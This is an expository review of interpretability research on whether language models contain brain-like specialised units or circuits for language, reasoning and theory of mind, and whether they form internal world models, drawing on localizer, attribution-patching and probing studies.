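The t-test measures how much a unit's response differs between two conditions, which may not reflect how important the unit is. A unit that every sum requires may respond equally to easy and hard sums and so have a t near zero. Another unit may respond more strongly to hard sums even though no later layer uses its activation. Circuit analysis instead selects parts of a model for their effect on the answer, which is one reason its results can differ.

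The two sets of items in a single comparison also differ in several ways. The hard sums contain larger numbers than the easy ones, so a unit that only detects three-digit numbers could be mistaken for an arithmetic unit. Sentences differ from non-words in grammar, meaning, familiarity and how the model divides them into tokens. Non-words usually split into more tokens, and AlKhamissi and colleagues cut every text to at most 12 tokens, so the models probably received fewer non-words than real words. Jamaa and colleagues recommend adding multiplication, logic puzzles and memory tasks. For theory of mind, they suggest keeping only units selected by two different comparisons.

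Because the method selects a fixed percentage of units, it would return 1,310 "theory of mind units" from LLaMA-3-8B even if no unit responded differently to false-belief and photograph stories. The risk of false positives is serious because the test compares only ten stories of each kind, and a few unusual stories can give many units a high t-value by chance. Tsvilodub and colleagues reduced the risk by keeping only units with a statistically significant difference, up to 1% of all units.

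Ablation can also do more damage than intended. Each layer adds to the running vector, so setting one entry to zero after layer 20 removes everything the first 20 layers added to it. If that entry is normally far from zero, later layers receive a vector unlike any in training. Some entries have unusually large activations in almost every text. A localizer that picked many of these would find units that are essential to the model as a whole, and a random sample with fewer of them would be a poor control.

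### Units shared by grammatical rules

Comparing nearly identical sentences can avoid some of these problems. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for units that respond differently to a correct sentence and an almost identical incorrect one. They tested seven models on the 67 kinds of grammatical contrast in BLiMP, with 1,000 sentence pairs for each. Topic and sentence length hardly differ within a pair, so they cannot easily explain the difference in a unit's response.

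When the researchers split the pairs for a contrast in half and selected the top 1% of units from each half, 63% to 95% of the units were the same, depending on the contrast, compared with 1% expected by chance. Switching off the units found with one half lowered accuracy on the other half by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points for random units. Across models, the average drop ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in Gemma-3-4B.

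These figures help interpret the much greater damage in the language network study. Two models appear in both studies. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the general language units lowered the BLiMP score by 8.5 points, while switching off the units for the contrast being tested lowered it by only 4.1. In Mistral-7B, the drops were 21.6 and 12.7 points. So units chosen with sentences and non-words matter more for a grammatical rule than units chosen with examples of that rule. The general language units probably support something more basic than grammar, such as recognising words or keeping the running vector in a usable state.

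Kryvosheieva and colleagues also tested whether different rules use the same units. Three kinds of agreement stood out:

- A determiner has to match its noun, as in "these apples" rather than "this apples".
- A verb has to match its subject, as in "Ana sighs" rather than "Ana sigh".
- A word such as "herself" has to match the person it refers to.

Different kinds of agreement shared about 15% to 23% of their units with each other on average, but only 6% to 8% with contrasts that did not involve agreement. Russian and Chinese showed a similar pattern. In Gemma, agreement in English shared about 10% of its units with agreement in Russian, compared with 2% for Chinese. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar shared more units for matching verbs to subjects.

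Some of the shared units may respond to unexpected words in general, not just to agreement. As a control, the researchers replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the grammar correct. The units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, only slightly less than the units for some kinds of agreement overlapped with each other.

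No unit in any model was among the top 1% for all 67 contrasts, although one in Gemma was for 52. Kryvosheieva and colleagues take this as evidence against units that serve grammar as a whole. If they are right, a model's "language network" is a mixture of units with different functions, and it resembles the human network mainly in its average response. But grammar could still have a common mechanism that is spread thinly over many units or lies along directions that combine many entries of the running vector. A search for the top 1% of single entries would miss either kind.

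### A model with a brain-like layout

In the brain, neurons with similar functions tend to lie close together, whereas the units of an ordinary model have no position. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, gave a model such a layout. They started with Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which processes text, images and sound, and placed all its units on one flat sheet. They then trained it further on 4,364 videos to keep its original abilities while making nearby units respond alike. The added training penalty was

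spatial loss = ½ × (1 − correlation between similarity and closeness)

where similarity is the correlation between two units' activations, and closeness is 1 / (1 + their distance on the sheet). If nearby units always behaved most alike, in perfect proportion to their closeness, the loss would be zero.

The researchers ran localizers for three brain networks on the resulting model, Topo-Omni. They measured each unit group's preference for one kind of text over another as d′, the difference between its average responses to the two kinds divided by the standard deviation of those responses.

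| Units | Comparison | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Sentences and non-words | 1.39 |
| Multiple demand | Mathematics problems and stories about beliefs or photographs | 0.54 |
| Theory of mind | False beliefs and outdated photographs | 0.15 |

A d′ of 0.15 means the responses to the two kinds of story overlapped almost completely. In a stricter analysis of single units, no theory of mind unit passed the p < 0.001 threshold used for every other category, so the researchers relaxed it to p < 0.05. The multiple demand comparison is also broad, because mathematics problems differ from stories in far more than difficulty.

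The layout is weak evidence about whether models naturally resemble brains. A copy trained on the same videos without the spatial loss had about as many selective units, with equally strong preferences, but they were scattered across the sheet. The groups therefore exist in an ordinary model, and the spatial loss mainly moved their members closer together. It did this less effectively for language and reasoning than for vision and hearing.

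Tests on Topo-Omni's visual units show the kind of evidence that is missing for reasoning. Suppressing the 10% of units that most preferred faces reduced face recognition almost to zero, but the model could still recognise bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units for those other categories left face recognition largely intact. No such test was reported for the language, multiple demand or theory of mind units.

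With a model that accepts images, researchers could also run a closer equivalent of the reasoning tests given to people with aphasia. They could switch off the model's language units and then show it a shape puzzle. In Topo-Omni, however, images pass through the same final module as text, so a failure could still mean that the model can no longer take in the puzzle or give an answer.

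## Whether language and reasoning tasks use separate circuits in models

Circuit analysis, unlike a localizer, selects parts of a model by their effect on the answer. Three studies have used it to test whether models develop separate parts for language and reasoning during training, as Mahowald and colleagues thought they might.

### Attribution patching

Researchers can use activation patching to test whether a neuron affects a model's choice of verb. They run the model on "The keys on the table", which calls for "are", but give the neuron the activation it had for "The key on the table", which calls for "is". If the model's preference for "are" falls, the neuron was contributing to it. This test needs a separate run for every neuron, and a large model can have more than 2 million.

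Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with a linear approximation. It estimates every effect at once from two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. For a single neuron, the estimate is

attribution = (activation for "keys" − activation for "key") × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the score, the model's preference for "are" over "is", changes with the neuron's activation. If the activations are 2.0 and 0.5 and the gradient is 0.2, the attribution is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.3, so patching this neuron should lower the score by about 0.3. The attribution is zero if a neuron distinguishes "keys" from "key" but doesn't influence the verb, or if it influences the verb but responds equally to both texts. The method therefore leaves out anything the model needs equally for both texts, such as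 recognising English words.

Researchers can apply the same method to the connections between components. Each attention head or feed-forward block takes as input the sum of what earlier components added to the running vector, so researchers can replace one component's contribution to the input of one later component. Two of the three studies analyse these connections and average the gradient over several blends of the two texts to make the approximation more accurate.

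### Overlap and cross-task faithfulness

Once researchers have a set of important parts for each of two tasks, they can compare the sets:

overlap = parts in both sets / parts in either set

The Jaccard index, or intersection over union, is the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number of distinct neurons in the two sets combined. Two sets of 1,000 neurons that share 229 contain 1,771 distinct neurons, so they overlap by 229 / 1,771 = 12.9%. If they share 58, the overlap is 58 / 1,942 = 3.0%.

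Overlap counts every component equally, although some matter far more than others. In an extreme example from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), a circuit contained at least 90% of a known circuit's components but recovered none of the model's performance.

Cross-task faithfulness measures whether the circuit for one task can carry out another. To test an arithmetic circuit on grammar, researchers run the model on "The keys on the table" and leave the arithmetic circuit alone. They replace everything outside it with activations from "The key on the table". Then

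faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score for the altered text) / (score of the intact model − score for the altered text)

Suppose the intact model's preference for "are" is 4 after "keys" and −4 after "key". If a circuit keeps the preference after "keys" at 2.8, its faithfulness is (2.8 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.85. A score of 0 means the circuit contributes nothing, and 1 means it does as well as the whole model. Scores above 1 are possible because a circuit can leave out parts that reduce the preference for the right answer.

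### Low overlap even among grammar tasks

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Five tasks tested formal competence. They covered subject–verb agreement, gendered pronouns, the choice between "never" and "ever", naming the category that roses belong to, and forming the plural of invented nouns such as "trult". The other five tested functional competence:

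- working out who receives a bottle of water when Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives it away
- tracking which box contains an apple
- recalling the colour of an object on a table
- choosing a plausible end date for a war that began in 1842
- naming a country's capital

For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. The circuits were small, averaging 0.7% of a model's connections for subject–verb agreement and 3.0% for the colours of objects. The table gives median results for pairs of different tasks.

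| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Formal circuits overlapped with one another only slightly more than they did with functional ones, whereas they should overlap strongly if models had a unified language network. The clearest overlap was between circuits for closely related tasks. The circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country overlapped by 0.43, and those for the three tasks about people and objects in a scene overlapped by an average of 0.27.

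Formal and functional tasks separated more clearly when the researchers measured cross-task faithfulness, or how well the circuit for one task performs another. Grouping tasks by this measure put all five formal tasks in one cluster, separate from the functional tasks. The division was sharper when they repeated the analysis with whole components or single neurons instead of connections. But the formal circuits are far from interchangeable. Their median cross-task faithfulness was 0.11, so a typical grammar circuit recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another grammar task.

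Much of the overlap came from the feed-forward blocks, all of which belonged to every circuit. Removing the connections common to all tasks shrank the circuits by at least half, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. Sentence processing does not fully explain the overlap. In Llama-3 8B, circuits for bare sums such as "25 + 3 =" and for repeating random tokens overlapped with the grammar circuits by an average of 0.09, nearly as much as the circuits for functional tasks posed in sentences did.

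### Forty-six tasks in larger models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger separation. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights and grouped 46 tasks into four domains, each named after the abilities of a human brain network. The formal reasoning tasks covered arithmetic, logic and computer code. In a typical physical task, the model had to determine whether charcoal absorbs or reflects a flashlight's beam, and in a typical social task, how Ali feels after winning or losing a competition. The researchers used only problems where the model answered both versions correctly.

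For each task, the researchers selected the 0.1% of feed-forward neurons with the highest positive attribution, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. To test the neurons' effect, they patched those selected for one task while the model performed another, replacing each neuron's activation with the one it would have had on the altered version of the second task.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
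|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Overall, the circuits for different tasks overlapped by 12.9% within domains and 3.0% across them. Patching lowered accuracy by 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 across them. Formal reasoning has the most weight in both within-domain figures because it supplies 190 of the 290 pairs of tasks that share a domain. If each domain counted equally, the within-domain averages would be 11.4% for overlap and 19.1 points for accuracy loss, still well above the figures across domains. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in accuracy loss was not statistically significant (p = 0.07 in one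 direction and 0.15 in the other).

The published overlaps are averages of the Jaccard index. For two sets of 1,000 neurons, they correspond to about 229 shared neurons when the tasks are from the same domain and 58 when they are from different domains. Two random sets of this size, each containing 0.1% of a model's neurons, would share about one neuron, an overlap of 0.05%. The expected number might be two, because only neurons with positive attributions were eligible. Tasks from different domains therefore share far fewer neurons than tasks from the same domain, but still dozens of times more than expected by chance.

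Han and colleagues also had an algorithm sort the tasks into four groups using only the overlaps. They compared these groups with the human domains using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The score was 0.78, so the groups matched the domains closely but not perfectly.

### Varying the wording and the ability separately

Grammar tasks and sums usually differ in vocabulary as well as in the ability they require. To separate these two differences, Kisako and colleagues gave models the same arithmetic in digits ("2 * 1 + 3") and in words ("two times one plus three"). In another task, the models had to write a sum out in words without calculating it. This task should share a circuit with sums in digits if circuits depend on vocabulary, whereas calculations in digits and in words should share one if circuits depend on ability.

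The researchers tested five models with about 2 to 8 billion weights and kept the 2.5% of connections with the largest attributions. The table shows cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well each circuit in Qwen3-8B performed four of the tasks.

| Circuit found for | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Writing out a sum | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
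| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Writing out a sum | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The circuits for sums in digits and in words were nearly interchangeable, which supports the idea that circuits follow ability. The brain's multiple demand network also responds to arithmetic in either format. The circuit for writing out a sum also performed sums fairly well, but Kisako and colleagues attribute this to extra connections in circuits of a fixed size. When they instead used the smallest circuit for each task that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 on that task, the transfer shrank, and arithmetic and language separated more clearly.

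Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and linguistic circuits do not interact causally, a stronger claim than their results support. In Qwen3-8B, the arithmetic circuits contributed nothing to subject–verb agreement, but the agreement circuit recovered 0.24 on sums, or 40% of what the arithmetic circuit recovered. Llama-3.1-8B showed some transfer in both directions. The researchers also warn that a few shared connections can matter a lot, so low overlap does not prove that two mechanisms are independent.

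They also looked for the shared mechanism for nesting that priming experiments in people had suggested. One task asked which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first, and another asked a similar question about the structure of sentences such as "many students study" and "students often study". In Qwen3-8B, neither circuit performed the other's task well, with scores of 0.14 and 0.18. But the circuit for parsing sums was also poor at calculating them (0.24), so the models may not calculate by working out the structure of a sum first. Kisako and colleagues cite evidence that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb. If so, the test could not have found a parser shared with grammar, because the models' arithmetic doesn't use one.

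### Why the studies disagree

The results of the studies by Hanna and colleagues and by Han and colleagues are closer on grammar than their conclusions suggest. Grammar tasks overlapped with each other by 15% in the first study and 9.9% in the second. The studies differ mainly in how much grammar tasks overlapped with other tasks, which was 11% in the first and 1.0% in the second.

Much of this difference probably comes from how strictly each study selected parts. A circuit that can perform a task needs everything between the input and the answer, including parts that all tasks use. The top 0.1% of neurons includes only those that most affect the choice between two answers. When Han and colleagues widened their selection to the top 5%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, close to Hanna and colleagues' figures. Specialised neurons therefore seem to sit among many others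 that serve several domains.

The studies also counted different things. The first study mostly examined connections, and its "neurons" are entries in the vectors that components add to the running vector. The second study counted neurons inside the feed-forward blocks, which are more likely to each have one function.

The choice of tasks also matters. Five of the eight language tasks in the larger study test agreement, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that different kinds of agreement share units while many other grammatical rules do not. The smaller study had more varied grammar tasks. Its functional tasks covered world knowledge, reasoning and situation tracking, which don't all use the same network in people, so low overlap among them is compatible with a brain-like organisation.

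Model size and ability could also contribute. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis on GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, and found only a division between language and everything else. Without the language tasks, the separation was weak (p = 0.05). GPT-2 could do the language tasks but scored between 3% and 9% on the others, below the 25% expected by chance, because it usually preferred the same answer to both versions of a problem. The researchers conclude that the separation between kinds of reasoning depends on the model being able to reason. This is plausible, but GPT-2 has so few neurons that the top 0.1% is only about 37, which makes the measured overlaps unreliable. A better test would compare checkpoints of one large model as it learns each kind of task.

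### Why removing language neurons spares reasoning

In the localizer study, switching off 1% of a model's units could make it unable to do any task given as text. Han and colleagues found that patching the language neurons lowered accuracy on other tasks by only about half a point. These results are compatible because the experiments removed different things.

A localizer can select units that the model needs to read any text. Attribution patching leaves most of these out because it compares "The keys" with "The key", and the model needs these units to read both. The researchers also measured attributions only at the last token before the answer, after the model had read most of the text. The neurons they found mainly help the model choose the right word form, and a model can get that wrong and still understand a physics problem.

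The localizer study also used a more destructive kind of ablation, setting entries of the running vector to zero. Hanna and colleagues point out that a localizer is prone to select entries up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and that merely storing these imprecisely can ruin a model's performance. Two other papers make it plausible that damage to a few units could affect every ability:

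- *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a small set of neurons that stay highly active whatever the task.
- Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for groups of units that tend to be active together. Switching off certain groups, typically with less than 2% of the units, severely impaired the models.

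Selecting units by how they respond can also miss the ones that matter for an ability. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) cites a study by Le and Li in which neurons that preferred one language, such as French, were not specifically necessary for that language. This may be why Jamaa and colleagues found no clear specialisation for mathematics or theory of mind with localizers, whereas attribution patching revealed some.

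Patching has the opposite weakness, because it can leave a neuron's activation almost unchanged. For example, a neuron that tracks singular and plural has nearly the same activation when "calm lake" is replaced with "plowed earth" in a physics question. Patching that neuron wouldn't lower the model's accuracy, even if the model needed it. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the test in Qwen2.5-32B by setting neurons to zero. Zeroing language neurons lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on language tasks and 0.7 points on the others. The separation remained, although the effect on language was less than half as large as with patching.

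They also asked this model how two rubber bands would differ after one had spent several days in a hot car. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, the answer had grammatical errors but correct physics. When they set the physical reasoning neurons to zero instead, the answer was grammatical but got the physics wrong. This is only one question, but the output remained readable after they zeroed tens of thousands of neurons.

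The model without its language neurons therefore differs from a person with severe aphasia. S.A. and the other patients had trouble both understanding and producing sentences, whereas the model still understood the question. Han and colleagues suggest that the language neurons in early layers parse the text for the reasoning systems. But if reasoning depended on the neurons they patched, patching them should have impaired it more. The neurons that parse the text are probably among those the comparison left out.

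### How closely the domains match brain networks

Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner. They assigned each task to a domain based on what the corresponding brain network generally does. This is a reasonable guess for an arithmetic problem, but a less certain one for judging whether it is wrong to let a colleague take the blame. None of the nine social tasks is a false-belief test, and some may need only word associations, such as between "won" and "joyful".

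The study groups logic with arithmetic and code, but Kean and colleagues found that harder syllogisms engage brain areas outside the multiple demand network. If models do use the same neurons for arithmetic and syllogisms, their organisation differs from the brain's in this respect. The match with the multiple demand network is also incomplete because that network responds more as problems get harder, and attribution patching cannot show whether the model's neurons do the same, since it compares two problems of similar difficulty.

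Tasks in the same domain also resemble one another in ways that have little to do with reasoning. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples followed by a new one. In three of the four logic tasks, the only change between versions is that "Which is right?" becomes "Which is wrong?". A neuron that responds to the word "wrong" could have a high attribution in all three without taking part in the deduction.

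To test whether shared topics explained the separation, the researchers grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were instead of by shared neurons. Grouping with the best of four similarity measures, which used a model trained to compare sentence meanings, matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, compared with 0.78 for grouping by neurons. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict, but this effect was much smaller after controlling for sentence meaning (a coefficient of 0.14) than after controlling for the three simpler measures (0.38 to 0.47). Topic therefore explains part of the separation, though apparently not all of it. A stricter test would use social, physical and arithmetic questions about the same story, such as the one about Ana's apples.

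The study also leaves out all attention heads and 99.9% of the feed-forward neurons for any one task. Attention heads could be less specialised. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) describes how tasks can reuse the same heads, though a shared head may respond to different facts or affect later components differently in each task. Two tasks could therefore share most of their heads but use them for different computations.

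Conversely, separate circuits in a model don't have to compute what the corresponding brain networks compute. Neurons dedicated to arithmetic, for example, could apply rules of thumb that no person uses. The evidence supports a similar division of labour in models and brains, but there is little evidence on whether they take the same steps. The models tested also had to answer immediately, so the results don't show which neurons a reasoning model uses while it writes out its steps.

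### Modules found without predefined tasks

In all three studies, the researchers chose the tasks and their groups in advance. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, instead let an algorithm find groups of neurons and work out what kind of text activates each group. They recorded the feed-forward neurons of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, on a varied set of instructions. The algorithm then assigned every neuron and every text to one of a fixed number of modules, moving them one at a time to maximise

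quality = average activation within modules × balance of module sizes

The first factor is high when a module's neurons respond strongly to the texts in that module. Without the second factor, the algorithm could produce one huge module and many tiny ones.

With 10 modules, some of the groups corresponded to programming, mathematics and writing. With 20, programming split into areas such as debugging and systems software, and writing split into creative, formal and professional styles. In the 7-billion-weight model, the average activations of 15 modules were enough to identify a text's category about 82% of the time. Mathematics and code activated similar modules, as in the study by Han and colleagues.

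These modules are weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than circuits are. The algorithm had to place each neuron in exactly one module, so it would have produced separate groups even if most neurons served several functions. Yu and colleagues also grouped the neurons by activation without switching any off. Several of the modules correspond to subjects or styles of writing rather than to anything like a brain network.

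The studies also differ on how separate language is from other abilities. Yu and colleagues often found the modules for linguistics and translation at a hub between the others, and they suggest that many domains draw on these abilities. In the circuit study, language neurons were the most separate of all. The methods could explain this difference. Yu and colleagues averaged activations over every token of a text, so their modules can include neurons that help to read any text. The circuit study's comparison of "keys" and "key" removes most of these neurons.

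### Why separate machinery might emerge

The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and one explanation for its specialised areas is that using a small, dedicated set of neurons for each task saves energy. Han and colleagues point out that this cannot explain specialisation in language models, because training does not penalise a model for using more neurons. The need to save energy may still have shaped the brain, but separate circuits can develop without it.

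Models may benefit from keeping different computations apart. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may need to deduce who could have committed the murder, guess at motives and work out the path of a bullet, while also following the grammar. If the same neurons represented all of this at once, the signals could interfere with one another, and learning could suffer because a change that improved the model's physics might damage its grammar.

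The results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it. Researchers could test it by training models that cannot form separate groups of neurons and checking whether they learn more slowly or forget more. Alternatively, the separation may reflect the training data. *Decodable But Not Detachable* links modularity to the granularity of that data, and sums, programs and stories often appear in different documents. A model could then develop separate machinery for each because it rarely needs to combine them, which is nearly the opposite of the situation in the detective novel.

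Han and colleagues compare the similarity between models and brains to the independent evolution of wings in birds and bats, which suggests that wings are a good solution to a common problem. But models learn from text written by people, whose brains already had separate networks for language and reasoning. Some of the separation in models could therefore come from how people think and write, rather than having arisen independently. The comparison would be stronger if the same division appeared in a system that had learned to reason without human text.

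## Where models represent the world that a text describes

A model can have separate neurons for physical and social reasoning and still lack an internal record of the scene it is reading about. In *What does it mean to understand language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) argue that the brain's language network also lacks such a record and extracts only a shallow meaning, based on how people use words. They argue that to understand a text deeply, a person has to pass that meaning on to other brain systems, a step they call exportation. Those systems build models of the minds, objects and places the text describes.

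Casto and colleagues base part of their case on the finding that the language network responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a plausible sentence about walking a dog. They also cite evidence from people with severe aphasia. The clearest case of the language network exporting information to another system involves the theory of mind network, which responds to stories about beliefs even when readers don't have to answer a question afterwards. Casto and colleagues acknowledge that strong evidence so far covers very few systems.

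The proposal leads to two predictions about language models. Suppose a text describes Ana putting her apples in a basket and carrying the basket into the kitchen. The apples are now in the kitchen, although this is never stated. A model that resembled only the language network would represent the words, the sentence structure and what people usually write about apples and kitchens. It might still answer "the kitchen" when asked where the apples are, because the word appeared recently and fits the question, but it would not represent the apples' location.

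A model with counterparts of the brain's other systems would have what researchers call a world model, an internal representation of the situation that a text describes, which the model uses to work out what follows. This representation would change when Ana moved, and the model would use it for every answer that depends on where the apples are. Casto and colleagues see early models such as GPT-2 as the clearest examples of shallow understanding, and think that larger models trained only on text can develop brain-like specialisation beyond language.

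### Board positions and maps

To find out whether a model represents some fact, researchers train a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts the fact from the model's activations. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) probed a small transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model received only the names of squares, never the rules or a picture of the board. After it had trained on 20 million random games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time.

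A probe could classify each square as empty, black or white with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% when the model had random weights. This probe was a small neural network, and a simpler linear probe was wrong more than 20% of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains that the linear probe did worse because the model represents each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent. A linear probe works when its labels are also defined relative to the current player.

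Li and colleagues also adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, so the model was using its representation of the board to choose moves.

Unlike most text, an Othello transcript records every move of a game with simple rules. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Llama 2 models represent where real places are. They gave the models the names of nearly 40,000 places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. In the largest model, the probe explained 91% of the variance for places it had not been trained on. Another probe, trained to predict when historical figures died, explained 84% of the variance.

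The model might represent only which country a place is in, leaving the probe to learn where each country lies. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole countries when training the probe. Its average error on those countries more than doubled but stayed well below chance. The probe tended to place an omitted country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong coordinates. This is weak evidence for a map inside the model. Such a map would also be general knowledge, which a model can have without tracking where Ana's apples are.

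In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied text closer to a described scene, with sentences such as "The cup is above the table." They found directions in a Llama 3.2 model's activations that corresponded to relations such as above, below and left. Pushing the activations along one of these directions often changed the relation that the model stated. But the text had named the relation, so the edit may have changed a representation of the word "above" rather than of the cup's position. A better test is whether a model represents facts that the text leaves unstated.

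### Decodable information and used information

A fact is decodable if a probe can predict it from a model's activations, but the model may still make no use of it. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) describes a transformer trained to extract a digit of a number written in a given base. Probes could decode intermediate quantities of the calculation, but the model's output did not depend on them in the way the probe results suggested. Some of these quantities were highly decodable even before training, when the model could not do the task.

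*The Objective Decides* (2026) reports a similar gap in a model trained to predict how physical systems change. A probe could almost perfectly decode a conserved quantity (one that stays constant as the system changes), but the model didn't use it. When the researchers changed the training to reward keeping that quantity constant, the same direction in the activations began to affect the model's predictions. The gap between decodable and used information, unlike decodability alone, also predicted which models would fail in unfamiliar conditions.

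To show that a model uses a representation, researchers have to change that representation and check that the model's answer changes as expected. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues did this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), using short stories about two people and two drinks. In one story, Bob fills a jar with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, Llama-3-70B answers "coffee".

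The researchers proposed that the model first works out which drink in the story is the answer, here the second one, and then looks up what that drink was. To test this, they ran the model on another story, in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They then copied the running vector at the last token of this run into the run on the original story.

- When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", the answer to the other story.
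- When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer".

"Beer" is the wrong answer to both questions, but it is the first drink in the original story. So at those layers, the copied vector must have carried the instruction to look up the first drink, rather than the word "tea". The effect was consistent across 80 stories.

A model could look up a drink by its position without representing who knows what, so another experiment tested whether the model represents this. Some stories state whether Carla can see what Bob is doing. If she can't, the right answer when asked what she believes is in Bob's jar is "unknown". The researchers replaced the activations for the sentence saying that she can't see him with those for a sentence saying that she can. The model then gave the answer that would be right if she had watched him fill the jar.

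This is the behaviour a world model requires. Editing one fact about the scene changed the answer to what follows from that fact, although nobody edited the answer directly. The main experiments used one story template, and the prompt told the model when to answer "unknown", so the mechanism could be narrow. But Prakash and colleagues also found signs of it in a separate set of belief stories and in two other models.

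### Whether models keep a running record

Models can answer questions about where things are. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) compared models with 48 people on short stories in which objects move from place to place. People recalled an object's final location with 87% accuracy when there was a single object that stayed in one place, and with 65% accuracy when there were three objects with interleaved movements. Two models with about 70 billion weights stayed near 100% throughout. A model with 410 million weights matched people on an easier version that involved choosing between locations. Replacing familiar objects with made-up words or unlikely objects made little difference, so the models were not just guessing where such things usually belong.

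A model could get these answers right by updating a record after every sentence, or by searching the text once it receives the question. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested which method models use in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, with texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what each box contains, then describes objects being put in, removed or moved, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

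The researchers trained two kinds of probe on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the last token. One predicted which box each object was in, and the other predicted only whether an object was in the box named in the question. For objects mentioned in the text, the first kind was right less than 30% of the time (chance was about 12%). The second was right nearly 90% of the time (chance was 50%). The researchers also tested Llama-3.1-70B, and they conclude that models collect the relevant facts when the question arrives instead of keeping a record of every box.

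In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026), a linear probe on activations from Qwen2.5-7B recovered the location of every object after every sentence of a story with only 42.0% accuracy. A more elaborate decoder reached 98.1% on the same activations, but it did much of the tracking itself. It predicted where each person was and who held each object, learned when to carry these predictions forward from one sentence to the next, and applied a fixed rule that a held object is wherever its holder is.

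The two studies are compatible if the activations at the end of a sentence mostly record what has just happened. Liu's decoder could combine those events, and so could a language model once it had a question to answer. In the story about the apples, the model would store "Ana took the basket" and "Ana went to the kitchen" separately and combine them only when it needed the apples' location. That would be more than shallow understanding but less than a complete representation of the scene.

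### Concepts shared across languages

A world model should also represent things rather than words. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same content in different languages. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They approximated the model's neurons with a larger set of features that are easier to interpret, traced which features led to the answer, and tested what they had traced by changing those features in the original model.

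Of the 27 features the researchers had identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the original prompt. They could also change the language of the answer without changing its meaning. The first and last layers relied more on features specific to one language, and the middle layers relied more on shared ones, which suggests that the model determines the concept before the word.

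A model can share concepts across languages without working in English and translating at the end. English had an advantage in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the shared features had stronger direct connections to English words. But *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that shared representations form even when no language dominates the training data. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) averaged Llama 2 7B's representation of a concept over several languages and found that the model could still use the average to translate the concept.

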